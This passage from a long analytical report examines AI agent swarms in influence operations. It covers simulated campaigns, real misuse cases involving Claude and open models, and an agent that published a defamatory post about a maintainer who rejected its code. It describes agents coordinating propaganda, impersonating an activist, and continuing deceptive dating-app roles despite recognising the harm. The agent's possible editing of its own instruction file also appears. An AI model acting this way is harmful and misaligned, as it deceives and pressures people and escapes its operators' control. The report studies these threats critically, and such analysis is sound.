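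The article forecasts that swarms with enough feedback "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions much faster than people could. An A/B test compares two versions of a message, as the charity did when it sent out two emails and counted the gifts. Software can write a million pairs of messages, but the tests also need people to read them. By the strict standard used earlier, telling a 1.0% click rate from a 1.1% rate takes about 163,000 views per message. A million such tests, with two messages each, would take about 326 billion views, or roughly 40 for every person alive. A swarm could look for bigger differences, or pool the results of many small tests as Meta did when it trained AdLlama. Still, human attention would limit this loop long before machine speed did.

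Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran a covert campaign on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They cite this as an example of the limits on cost, pace and repetition that AI could help remove, while noting that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But writing more posts may not help a campaign reach more people. "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear," says Jonas Kunst, who helped lead the work, in UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026).

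The article also argues that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, since defenders can't inspect the swarms' decisions. Two research groups have built such simulations.

### Ten agents promoting a candidate

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California (USC) and partner universities built a small imitation of Twitter for *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They filled it with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told ten of the agents, the operators, to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only the operators knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against.

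In each of 50 rounds, agents saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts they followed and half chosen at random from the rest. They also saw how others had responded to their earlier posts. They could then post, comment, like, re-share or follow someone.

The researchers varied how organised the operators were. In the simplest condition, operators knew the goal but not who else was pursuing it. In another, their instructions also named their teammates. In the most organised condition, operators knew their teammates and held a planning session every five rounds. At each session, each operator received figures on how the team's recent posts had done and proposed three ideas. A separate agent then combined the ideas into a ranked list of five strategies, so the results of earlier posts fed into the plans for later ones.

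| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in which posts operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of operators' own posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
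| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

These figures come from the preprint, which reports three runs of each condition. The published version, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), reports ten runs of each and adds a simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them operators. The larger simulation gave consistent results, according to the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

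Even operators who knew only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to one another. Random re-sharing would have produced about 18% if every account had posted equally often, since nine of the other 49 accounts were operators. They probably found each other through the hashtag. So most of the coordination came from having the same task, and knowing who their teammates were added to it.

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as planning together. The preprint is inconsistent about what the agents were told. They write in the main text that operators got no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in the appendix that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the operators may have supported each other partly because the researchers asked them to.

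The statistical tests also overstate the evidence for some of the differences. The rise in similarity from 0.89 to 0.90 was highly significant in a test that treated each pair of posts as independent evidence, but all the posts in a condition came from three runs.

The planning sessions produced familiar tactics, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and agreeing on shared phrases. Ordinary users re-shared operators' posts more often when the operators planned together than when they only knew who their teammates were (1.19 versus 1.02 times per post). This comparison is the closest either simulation comes to measuring the value of feedback, but the sessions combined performance figures with discussion, so the small gain could have come from the figures or the discussion.

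The study measured use of the campaign's hashtag, not persuasion, and Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with the campaign. Ordinary users who already leaned the campaign's way adopted the hashtag quickly, more than 80% of them after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts, while opponents needed to see many more.

In the announcement, the USC researcher Luca Luceri says that this is "not a future threat" because it is already technically possible. That is a reasonable claim about coordination, since the agents coordinated without anyone directing their individual posts. But the announcement also describes a hypothetical wave of posts on X, Reddit and Facebook "without a single human being in the loop", even though it then explains that a person would set the goal and pick the team. It also includes Luceri's caution that the study was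 only a simulation.

### One cycle of IO Factory

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated an entire influence operation on a much larger scale. Three of the seven researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the *Science* article, so the simulation is not an independent test of that article's forecast.

The main runs had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 AI operators with public accounts. A manager agent directed the operators but couldn't post. One campaign tried to lower trust in public institutions, and a cycle worked roughly as follows.

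1. The manager reads a summary of the campaign's progress, including recent activity on the platform and how far the simulated users' trust has moved.
2. It revises its guidance and sends this privately to the operators.
3. Each operator selected to act sees a limited part of the platform. A language model chooses one action from a permitted list, such as posting, commenting or following someone, and a separate request to the model produces any text.
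4. A controller, which is software, checks the action against the operator's permissions, the stage of the campaign and the rules of the study. It carries out only the actions that pass.
5. The platform's feed and search rules determine who can see the new post. When a simulated user comes across it, the system may record an exposure.
6. A language model acting as a judge rates the post, and a formula converts the ratings into a change in that user's trust. The manager's later summaries include the results.

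The campaign had ten stages, from studying the population to a final evaluation. In the ninth stage, adaptation, the manager assessed progress and could continue, revise its guidance or send the campaign back to an earlier stage.

The formula in the last step multiplies seven numbers:

*change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's responsiveness × repetition × rate for this belief × direction × the judge's confidence*

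Suppose the judge gives a post attacking the courts 0.6 for persuasiveness, with a confidence of 0.9. The reader's trust in the account that posted it is 0.5, the rate for this belief is 0.1, the direction is −1, and the remaining numbers are 1. The reader's trust in public institutions then falls by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 10. These values are invented, but the simulator performs the same calculation. If the reader sees the same post again, the repetition number shrinks and the post has less effect.

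### What the campaigns achieved

The researchers paired each active run with an inactive one to separate the campaign's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. The inactive run had the same simulated users, platform and formula, but no operators or manager. For each of the 13 pairs per campaign, they subtracted the change in the inactive run from the change in the active one.

Trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 points more with the campaign than without it. A second campaign, which pursued two goals at once, raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130 points. All three effects were statistically significant, but they equaled only 1% to 3% of the scale, even though there was one operator for every ten users and about half the users had some recorded interaction with an operator. A social network with 100 million users would need ten million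 operator accounts to match that ratio.

By the end of the campaign against public institutions, about 43% of the simulated users' posts that the researchers measured were on its topic. They didn't count such posts in the inactive runs, so it is unclear how much of this the campaign caused.

Another run had 100,000 simulated users and 10,000 operators. Olejnik and colleagues use it to show that the system can run at that size. Their evidence about effects comes from the smaller runs.

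The main runs used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google that was capable enough to fill all these roles. This matters because OpenAI could block El and Zou's election material, but no company can block what people generate with a downloaded model on their own computers. Olejnik also reports runs with other open models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, and notes that the content can vary between models.

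### Was the operation fully autonomous?

The claim comes from Olejnik, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*. He says that the researchers specified what to influence, the direction of change and the operating boundaries, and that the agents then chose every action. The paper shows how much the boundaries covered. Before a run began, people had fixed

- the beliefs to change and the desired direction
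- the ten stages and the conditions for moving between them
- the actions each kind of agent could take at each stage
- the number of operators, the profiles of the simulated users and the rules of the feed
- the definition of each belief, the judge's instructions and the formula for belief change
- the maximum number of times the campaign could go through adaptation.

Once the run started, nobody approved messages or directed individual actions. In the terms used earlier, humans set only the goal and limits, so Olejnik is right that the decision cycle ran without people. Whether the campaign was "fully" autonomous is more doubtful. The agents wrote its arguments and picked its moves, but the researchers had already laid out its stages, which a human strategist would normally have to plan.

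The word "first" is also open to dispute. In a preprint ten months earlier, the USC operators that planned together had read their results and revised their tactics without human help. The AI Village agents had also campaigned among real people with little human involvement. IO Factory did, however, automate more stages of a campaign and run many more agents.

It also doesn't show that adapting to feedback made the campaign more effective. The inactive runs had no operators, so the comparison measures the effect of adding 1,000 agents that post propaganda. An open loop, in which the same operators posted under fixed guidance, might have done just as well. IO Factory's main results include no equivalent of the random-message groups in the larger health trials.

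The timing of the effects also gives reason to doubt that feedback helped. In the campaign with two goals, beliefs moved mostly while operators were publishing their first material. In the campaign against public institutions, they moved most during amplification, when operators were spreading material more widely. Both stages come before adaptation. But the manager could also send guidance earlier, and a campaign could return to earlier stages, so feedback may still have helped.

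### Feedback that a real campaign would not have

IO Factory's manager could see how far the simulated population's beliefs had moved. On a real platform, it would see likes, replies and perhaps views, which are poor proxies for belief. It would have to survey people to get anything like the simulator's measurement.

The cost depends on how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale, the strict standard used earlier requires about 870 people per group to detect a shift of 0.336, and about 5,800 to detect one of 0.13. At $2.50 per person, surveying both groups once would cost about $4,300 for the larger shift and $29,000 for the smaller. The campaign would also need a comparison group that had not seen its posts, which is hard to arrange when the posts are public. The simulator gave the manager exact measurements for free, as often as needed.

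A fairer test would show the manager only likes and replies, while the researchers kept measuring belief in the background. If the campaign did as well as before, that would suggest it could work with the feedback available on a real platform. The manager might instead learn to pursue likes even when doing so made the campaign less effective at changing beliefs.

### What follows for real audiences

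Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The formula is the main reason. If an account's trust value is positive, a post the judge considers an attack on public institutions can only lower the reader's trust or leave it unchanged. Propaganda may annoy real readers and raise their trust instead. The formula also has no term for forgetting, although the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in real people mostly faded.

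In the campaign against public institutions, the system processed about 597,000 exposures, or 60 per simulated user, and 90% of them changed the user's trust. Real people scrolling through a feed are unlikely to be affected by so many of the political posts they see. The simulated users' beliefs changed so readily that the campaign was likely to succeed as long as its operators kept producing relevant posts that the judge rated as persuasive.

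The judge is a weakness too. Olejnik and colleagues name no separate model for it, so the model that wrote the propaganda may also have rated it. They say future work should compare the judge's ratings with people's.

Other simulations raise doubts about whether language models behave enough like a real public. Bao (2026) simulated elections in *ElecTwit* with two candidates and 16 voters, and gave each agent scores for six political topics and several personality traits. These scores seemed to have little or no effect on how the agents voted, though Bao says more runs are needed to be sure. The agents also became obsessed with "ink", collectively demanding written proof. A campaign tested on voters like these could succeed or fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to people.

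Making the simulated public larger doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify their biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. Results from 50 agents may therefore not hold for 500, nor results from 10,000 for 100,000.

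Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found that simulated agents, like people, tend to connect with others who resemble them and are influenced by those around them, although their patterns of toxic posting differ from humans'. Such a simulation might be good enough to study how a post spreads through a network, but whether the post changes a reader's mind still needs testing on real people.

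The *Science* article suggests that repeated simulations could identify the limits of swarms' persuasive power. The two studies can't do this, because one didn't measure belief and the other defined in advance how belief responds to a post. They are better evidence of how agents organise a campaign. The agents stayed on task, supported each other and kept the campaign going without instructions for each post. These abilities probably carry over to real platforms to some extent, since writing a post or choosing what to re-share is much the same task whether the readers are real or simulated.

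Avoiding detection may be harder than the forecast suggests. The *Science* article expects swarms to vary their style and timing to evade detectors, but the USC operators' posts were far more alike than ordinary users' posts, which had a similarity score of about 0.62. The operators' re-shares also overlapped about three times as much as ordinary users' did, and both measures rose as the operators became more organised. Some similarity is unavoidable when everyone is promoting the same candidate, and the researchers didn't ask the operators to hide. Still, the announcement describes such group behaviour as a telltale sign that platforms could look for. IO Factory's main campaigns didn't include moderators removing accounts, which the researchers leave to future work.

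By October 2026, some of the same researchers were more cautious. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), including Olejnik and Kunst, write that there is "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with AI providing volume, translation and consistent personas while people provide local knowledge, credibility, strategic judgement and access to platforms. Operators in the simulations already had some of what people would provide, because each started with a working account on a platform built for the experiment.

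## Influence operations and frauds found in real use

IO Factory gave its agents working accounts and an audience that reliably responded, but real operators have to find both. They also conceal what they do, so most public knowledge of them comes from companies whose services they misused, and each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it can often watch operators plan a campaign and write its material, but loses sight of them once the campaign goes live. Social media companies see the posts and the public's responses, but usually not the instructions behind the posts.

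Neither of these two views covers the step that closes a persuasion loop, in which the audience's response changes the next message. The absence of this step from a company's report is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

### Claims of real-time adaptation

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described a commercial network that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on or like other people's posts. Claude was therefore choosing actions as well as drafting text. But a model can decide to like a post just by reading it, without any record of how people reacted to its earlier comments.

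GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, appears to gather information from people's profiles and use it to write material that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection", according to Vanderbilt University researchers who studied leaked documents (Axios, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). The researchers also say the company has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan (Defense One, 2025). A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly.

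"Adapts in real-time" could mean adapting within a conversation, which any chatbot can do, or learning which messages work across a whole audience. A company's internal documents may also describe what it hopes to build or sell rather than what its system already does.

Marketing claims about influence operations are sometimes true. In GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo describes an operation that used the company's models to write what looked like marketing materials. The materials said the operation ran fake social media campaigns, and OpenAI found that it did. But a firm that truthfully says it runs fake accounts can still exaggerate how well those accounts learn.

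The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes operators linked to the Chinese Communist Party who used AI to document their campaigns, and argues that this could let them refine their tactics in real time if nobody caught them. But the loop isn't autonomous if a person has to read the AI's reports and change the instructions.

### Three political operations that used Claude

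Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted. The one with the clearest lack of oversight was in Bangladesh. One person used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to generate invented Bengali news with Claude in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and smeared its opponents. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. Once the operator had set it up, the system turned the text into audio and video with little human involvement, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube.

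That script scheduled videos a month ahead. At one video a day, any change based on viewers' reactions would appear only after another 30 videos had gone out. The operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow, but seems to have decided this in advance, without measuring what worked. The material was also meant for livestreams, where an operator could read comments and change the subject, but Anthropic doesn't describe this happening. On this evidence, the operation was an open loop, in which viewers' reactions did not shape later content.

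Nobody had to approve the stories. Requiring approval would hardly have helped, because the only person who could have checked them was the operator, who had ordered fake news and was pleased that "no one knows the news is fake".

Members of an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, shared an AI agent that ran on Claude. The agent kept long-term memory files, with lists of approved sources and banned words, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The operators told the agent that it was now a particular real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts had no idea that an AI was involved.

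The loop was closed within each chat, because the agent's replies depended on what the contact had written. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If the agent used a contact's profile when it next wrote to him, it would also have been adapting over a longer period, based on his earlier answers. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened, or whether an operator had to pass the profiles to the agent.

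People checked at least some of the output. Anthropic found that a dedicated committee had to approve material and that content correctors reported to managers. It is unclear whether this review covered the live chats or only finished articles, videos and posts. The impersonated account sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, so the reviewers either accepted the false story or never saw it. Presumably their job was to keep the material in line with the group's politics. As in the Zurich experiment, people can review messages carefully and still let lies through because stopping lies is not their job.

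BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform aimed at Malaysia and sold access to it. The platform combined census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Dashboards showed the operators how many likes and views these accounts had generated for each politician or other target. Users could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views in support of the prime minister.

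The dashboards therefore measured mainly what the network itself had done. The figures would only show a program which posts the network's own accounts had viewed most, so they would be useless for choosing the next message. They may still have helped the company sell its service, because a client who sees a million views may believe that the service works. The company advertised the platform as "AI-driven" and "real-time", and the researchers described GoLaxy's content in similar terms.

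Anthropic's report contains a clear example of a closed loop, but it involves hacking rather than persuasion. AI agents working for a Russian espionage group tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until it evaded detection. Each test showed quickly, clearly and at almost no cost whether the software would be detected, and propagandists rarely get feedback like that.

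### Dating apps with invented people

Fraudsters get better feedback than propagandists because their victims pay. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude played about three-quarters of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked with at least 25,000 users. They accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user.

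The remaining profiles belonged to gig workers, who helped convince users that the app was genuine by doing things Claude couldn't, such as appearing on live video calls. Another AI model suggested three replies to each message a worker received, and the worker tapped one to send it. No one approved the messages that Claude's characters sent. At ten seconds a message, reading them all would have taken about 82 people working full time.

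Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and could buy more with in-app coins. Each purchase gave the studio a feedback signal very close to the outcome it wanted. The studio also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. It could have used either kind of information to change what the characters said, but Anthropic doesn't report that it did. The studio had instructed the characters to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, which suggests that a person wrote the approach in advance.

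The studio had enough users to learn quickly which instructions sold more coins, whereas the AI Village agents got only 17 donors in their second campaign. If 5% of the studio's users buy coins, a test of two sets of instructions on 12,500 users each would reliably detect an increase to about 5.8%, by the standard used earlier for political messages. A short program could then have moved most users to the better instructions without anyone at the studio reading a conversation.

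But the studio may not have needed to learn much. It charged for messages, so it made money from anything that kept people talking, and language models can keep a conversation going indefinitely. Claude does not seem to have had this aim. According to Anthropic, neither the payments nor the deception were visible from inside a conversation, and the instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but continued to play its character.

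The commercial objective therefore lay in how the studio charged its users, and the model that persuaded them was only playing a part. Someone who checked Claude's instructions for a persuasive goal might not have found one. In a related case from 2025, by contrast, someone offered other scammers a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for them, and those scammers knew what the messages were for.

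### Automated comments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) covers networks that Meta removed mainly in the first half of that year. All of them used generative AI, for tasks ranging from creating profile pictures to automating the production of text, images and video.

One of the more automated networks came from Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts and concluded that they belonged to an influence-for-hire business, probably with several clients. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists for audiences in countries including France, Iran and Togo. Clusters of cruder fake accounts used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, to make those posts seem popular and reach more people.

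Much of this automated conversation took place within the network. Software read a post from one fake account and wrote a comment from another, so it could ignore what real people said. The simulated operators at USC similarly directed most of their re-shares to one another. If the business had also counted how many real people each post reached and changed its comments accordingly, it would have had a closed loop that optimized for reach instead of persuasion. Meta doesn't describe the business doing this.

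Meta says such networks point to a shift towards AI built into automated systems, which can write, adjust and spread material with "minimal human intervention per unit of output". Human effort per unit can be tiny even when a person controls the campaign. Someone who spends a day planning a campaign that posts 50,000 comments puts in less than a second per comment, but still decides what the campaign is for, whom it targets and what it says. Meta also says in the report that it has not yet seen hostile actors deploy agents that plan, act and adapt by themselves "extensively at scale".

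The most useful feedback in Meta's report came from an operation that people seem to have run in the ordinary way. ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, placed favourable coverage of the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev on American websites while distributing surveys that asked Americans whether they viewed him positively. American campaigns test advertisements in a similar way, and the surveys could have shown whether the coverage worked. But ANO Dialog also used surveys as propaganda. Its questions were often leading, and it advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics. Answers to leading questions are a poor guide to what people think, so an operation that wants both propaganda and reliable feedback needs a separate survey for each.

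### Agents from Iran, China and Israel

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that AI agents had taken over much more of the work of running influence campaigns. A shortened reprint in the Indian Express, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, says that Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents from Chinese models that anyone can download. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The article relies on security researchers and on US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly.

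According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* summary, the officials called this one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. Those stages don't clearly include measuring how people respond and adjusting the messages accordingly, so the campaigns could have been autonomous in the officials' sense but still open loops. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the campaigns were relatively crude and mattered because they showed how much of the work publicly available AI could automate.

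#### The Iranian network

The Iranian campaign in the Times is almost certainly one that Meta had already described in August.

| | New York Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Identities | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego |
| Behaviour | Shared memes, tagged journalists and politicians | Ran meme accounts, tagged journalists and politicians |
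| Politics | Against the Republican Party | Included views against the Republican Party |
| Who ran it | AI agents | "Network operators" linked to Iran |

The last row is the relevant one here. Meta says that the operators created some of the content with AI, but it doesn't mention agents. The network had only 35 accounts on Meta's platforms, 31 of them on Instagram, so a few people could run it by hand. Meta used a different network, the Israeli commenting network, as its example of industrialised AI.

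Both descriptions could be right. Meta may have been unable to tell from the accounts' behaviour what was operating them, while US intelligence agencies may have had other evidence. The campaign may also have had many more accounts on other platforms. But for now, the claim that this network ran itself depends on the Times's unnamed sources, and Meta's description of the same accounts doesn't confirm it.

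Fewer details of the Chinese campaign are public. A summary in the newspaper Al Bayan reports only that US officials said China had tested the same methods.

#### IntelEye's thousand accounts

The Israeli company IntelEye has said more about its own work than any other operator. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, and Sellek said they weren't very successful. Before Israel's election, some agents supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

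Sellek says this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns. According to the Israeli news site ynet, he also said that the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement, and that in hindsight the company should have told the platforms about the experiment. Meta's spokesman said the activity looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms. Meta's automated systems removed most of the accounts on its services.

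If Sellek's description is accurate, people set a general goal, and agents then posted public comments about an election without anyone approving them. Real Israelis read the comments, whether this was research or a campaign. The agents could presumably see replies and likes, but it is unclear what they could learn from them, and nothing in the published accounts shows that they tracked which comments did best.

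IntelEye appears to be separate from the Israeli network in Meta's report, though they had similar numbers of Instagram accounts (about 1,000 working ones for IntelEye and 1,044 for the network). IntelEye's agents commented on Israeli politics, but Israel isn't on Meta's list of the countries that network targeted. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also treats them as separate operations, and says the New York Times seemed to have no information of its own about the one Meta found.

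### How far the operations reached

Investigators often rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Category One covers material that stays within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mean wider spread and more public exposure. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it described.

| Operation | Main means of distribution | Category |
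|---|---|---|
| Kenya, posts on domestic politics | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| French advertising agency, politics in many countries | About 70 fake news sites and linked X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| MEK | The group's own broadcasting and social media | 2 |
| Bangladesh | Video channels on several platforms | 3 |
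| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Sympathetic channels on Iranian apps and elsewhere | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates, against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake accounts on several platforms | 3 |
| Russia, in the Central African Republic | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |

In the operation with the highest rating, a Russian-speaking organiser supplied talking points, Claude helped turn them into scripts and posts, and the operation's radio station broadcast the results every day. Automated writing can fill 70 websites in a few weeks without giving people a reason to visit them. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them.

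The scale is fairly coarse. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several channels across platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. That lack of evidence sounds much like its reason for putting other operations in Category Two.

The ratings also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A video can reach a million people who already agree with it. A more serious problem for AI is that a private conversation can change someone's views without spreading anywhere. Even if the MEK's conversations with an activist's contacts had persuaded every one of them, they would add almost nothing to its rating. In trials, AI has been most persuasive in this kind of exchange, so the standard measure of success is least informative about what is probably AI's most effective use.

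Follower counts have similar limits. The Iranian network averaged a respectable 2,600 or so followers per Instagram account, but it attracted them with memes, and people who enjoy a joke about a politician often dislike the politician already. Unlike the trials, none of the reports measures changes in opinion.

### Whether detection still works

Meta concludes that it can still catch AI-run networks by their behaviour, because accounts that work together leave technical traces and patterns of activity even when their posts are convincing. It says its automated systems usually block advertisements from Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, before anyone sees them. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found little sign of a surge in inauthentic activity on X between 2024 and 2026. Each year, the company counted 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic accounts linked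 to Russia and a similar number linked to China, and the number of posts fell by half. It concludes that these operators are not widely using agents to create accounts, perhaps because they lack the skill or because X's defences are good enough.

This evidence is useful, but it covers only operations that somebody detected. Suppose 90 of 100 operations are clumsy and 10 are skilful, and platforms catch 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilful ones. They would catch 72 clumsy operations and one skilful one. If all 100 were clumsy, they would catch 80. An investigator would see a long list of failures in both cases, and in the first could easily dismiss the one skilful operation as an exception.

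Similarly, AI developers can't see what people do with downloaded models, which the operations in the Times used. As open models improve, the more capable operators may switch to them from services that developers can monitor. Reports like Anthropic's could then describe increasingly weak operations even as the average operation became stronger.

However, this argument only shows that good operations could exist unseen, and it could be made just as well if there were none. Larger operations are also harder to hide. To change an election result through public posts, an operation would probably have to reach a great many people, including some who report or study suspicious accounts. Private conversations avoid part of this problem, but each one reaches only one person, and the operator has to either impersonate someone that person trusts or get them to answer a stranger.

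The poor early results are also weak evidence about what will happen later. IntelEye's agents used one DeepSeek model in one experiment, and a better model may write better comments. But it wouldn't fix the accounts the company bought, nine out of ten of which didn't work. Progress in language models should help most with language problems, whereas several of these operations failed because they couldn't keep their accounts or find an audience.

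Clients may also slow automation, because a politician or government that pays for propaganda has a message to protect and may not want software to change it. In Kenya, the operator had settled the political messages before asking Claude to turn them into batches of 50 posts, and the MEK had its committee. People had less control over individual messages in the dating apps, the Bangladeshi operation and IntelEye's experiment. None of these had a known political client who would be embarrassed if an account said the wrong thing. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved in the Bangladeshi operation, and IntelEye's agents argued for both sides. If this pattern holds, the first fully autonomous persuasion loops found in real use are more likely to sell something than to campaign for a candidate.

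All these assessments predate the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which officials had feared agents might be used to influence. Finding more agent-run accounts from that campaign would show that operators had adopted the technology, but not that it had won any votes. Showing that it had would require evidence about voters, such as repeated surveys of people who had and hadn't seen the accounts, begun before the accounts were exposed.

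## AI agents that put pressure on people without being asked to

The people behind the campaigns and frauds in the previous section wanted to influence or deceive somebody, even when software did nearly all the work. An AI agent can also turn to persuasion during an unrelated job if one step needs a person's agreement. Suppose someone tells an agent to fix a bug in a program that volunteers maintain. The agent can write the fix alone, but a volunteer has to accept it. If the volunteer refuses, the agent can improve the code, ask its operator what to do, give up, or try to change the volunteer's mind.

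When a volunteer rejects an AI agent's code fix, the agent can try to change his mind with almost no effort, because it only has to write more text. Trying again also follows from the persistence people want in an agent when a file is missing or a command fails. An agent that treats a refusal as another obstacle will look for a way around it. This can be harmless, since a human programmer might also explain why the fix is worth having. It becomes a problem when the agent stops arguing about the code and attacks the volunteer's reputation or lies about who it is.

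Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking model learned over many rounds of training to talk users out of their trips. In two cases from 2026, agents pressured people during a single task, without further training.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which code changes proposed by outsiders go into the software. As Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainers were spending so much time on poor AI-written proposals that they required a human who could show an understanding of each change.

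On 10 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make matplotlib slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work across the internet. Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, had reserved the task for new programmers to practice on, and he closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

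The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and published an 1,100-word post about him on its own blog. It then replied to the refusal with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). In the post, the agent called him prejudiced and insecure, claimed he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". It later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, and continued proposing changes to other projects.

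The pressure didn't work on Shambaugh. He reports in a follow-up that the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, regardless of who wrote the code. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its post. He concludes that the post persuaded many people, though some of them may already have disliked rules against AI contributions.

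### What the operator had told the agent

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's main instruction file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had orders to check regularly for replies to its proposals and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

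The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out. The operator's statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradict the rest of the statement, probably because a "not" is missing.

The instruction file, known in OpenClaw as the agent's "soul", described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent was instructed to have strong opinions, push back, and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. Its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. The file contained nothing about retaliation or winning over maintainers. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of its combative instructions itself.

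### Evidence for and against human direction

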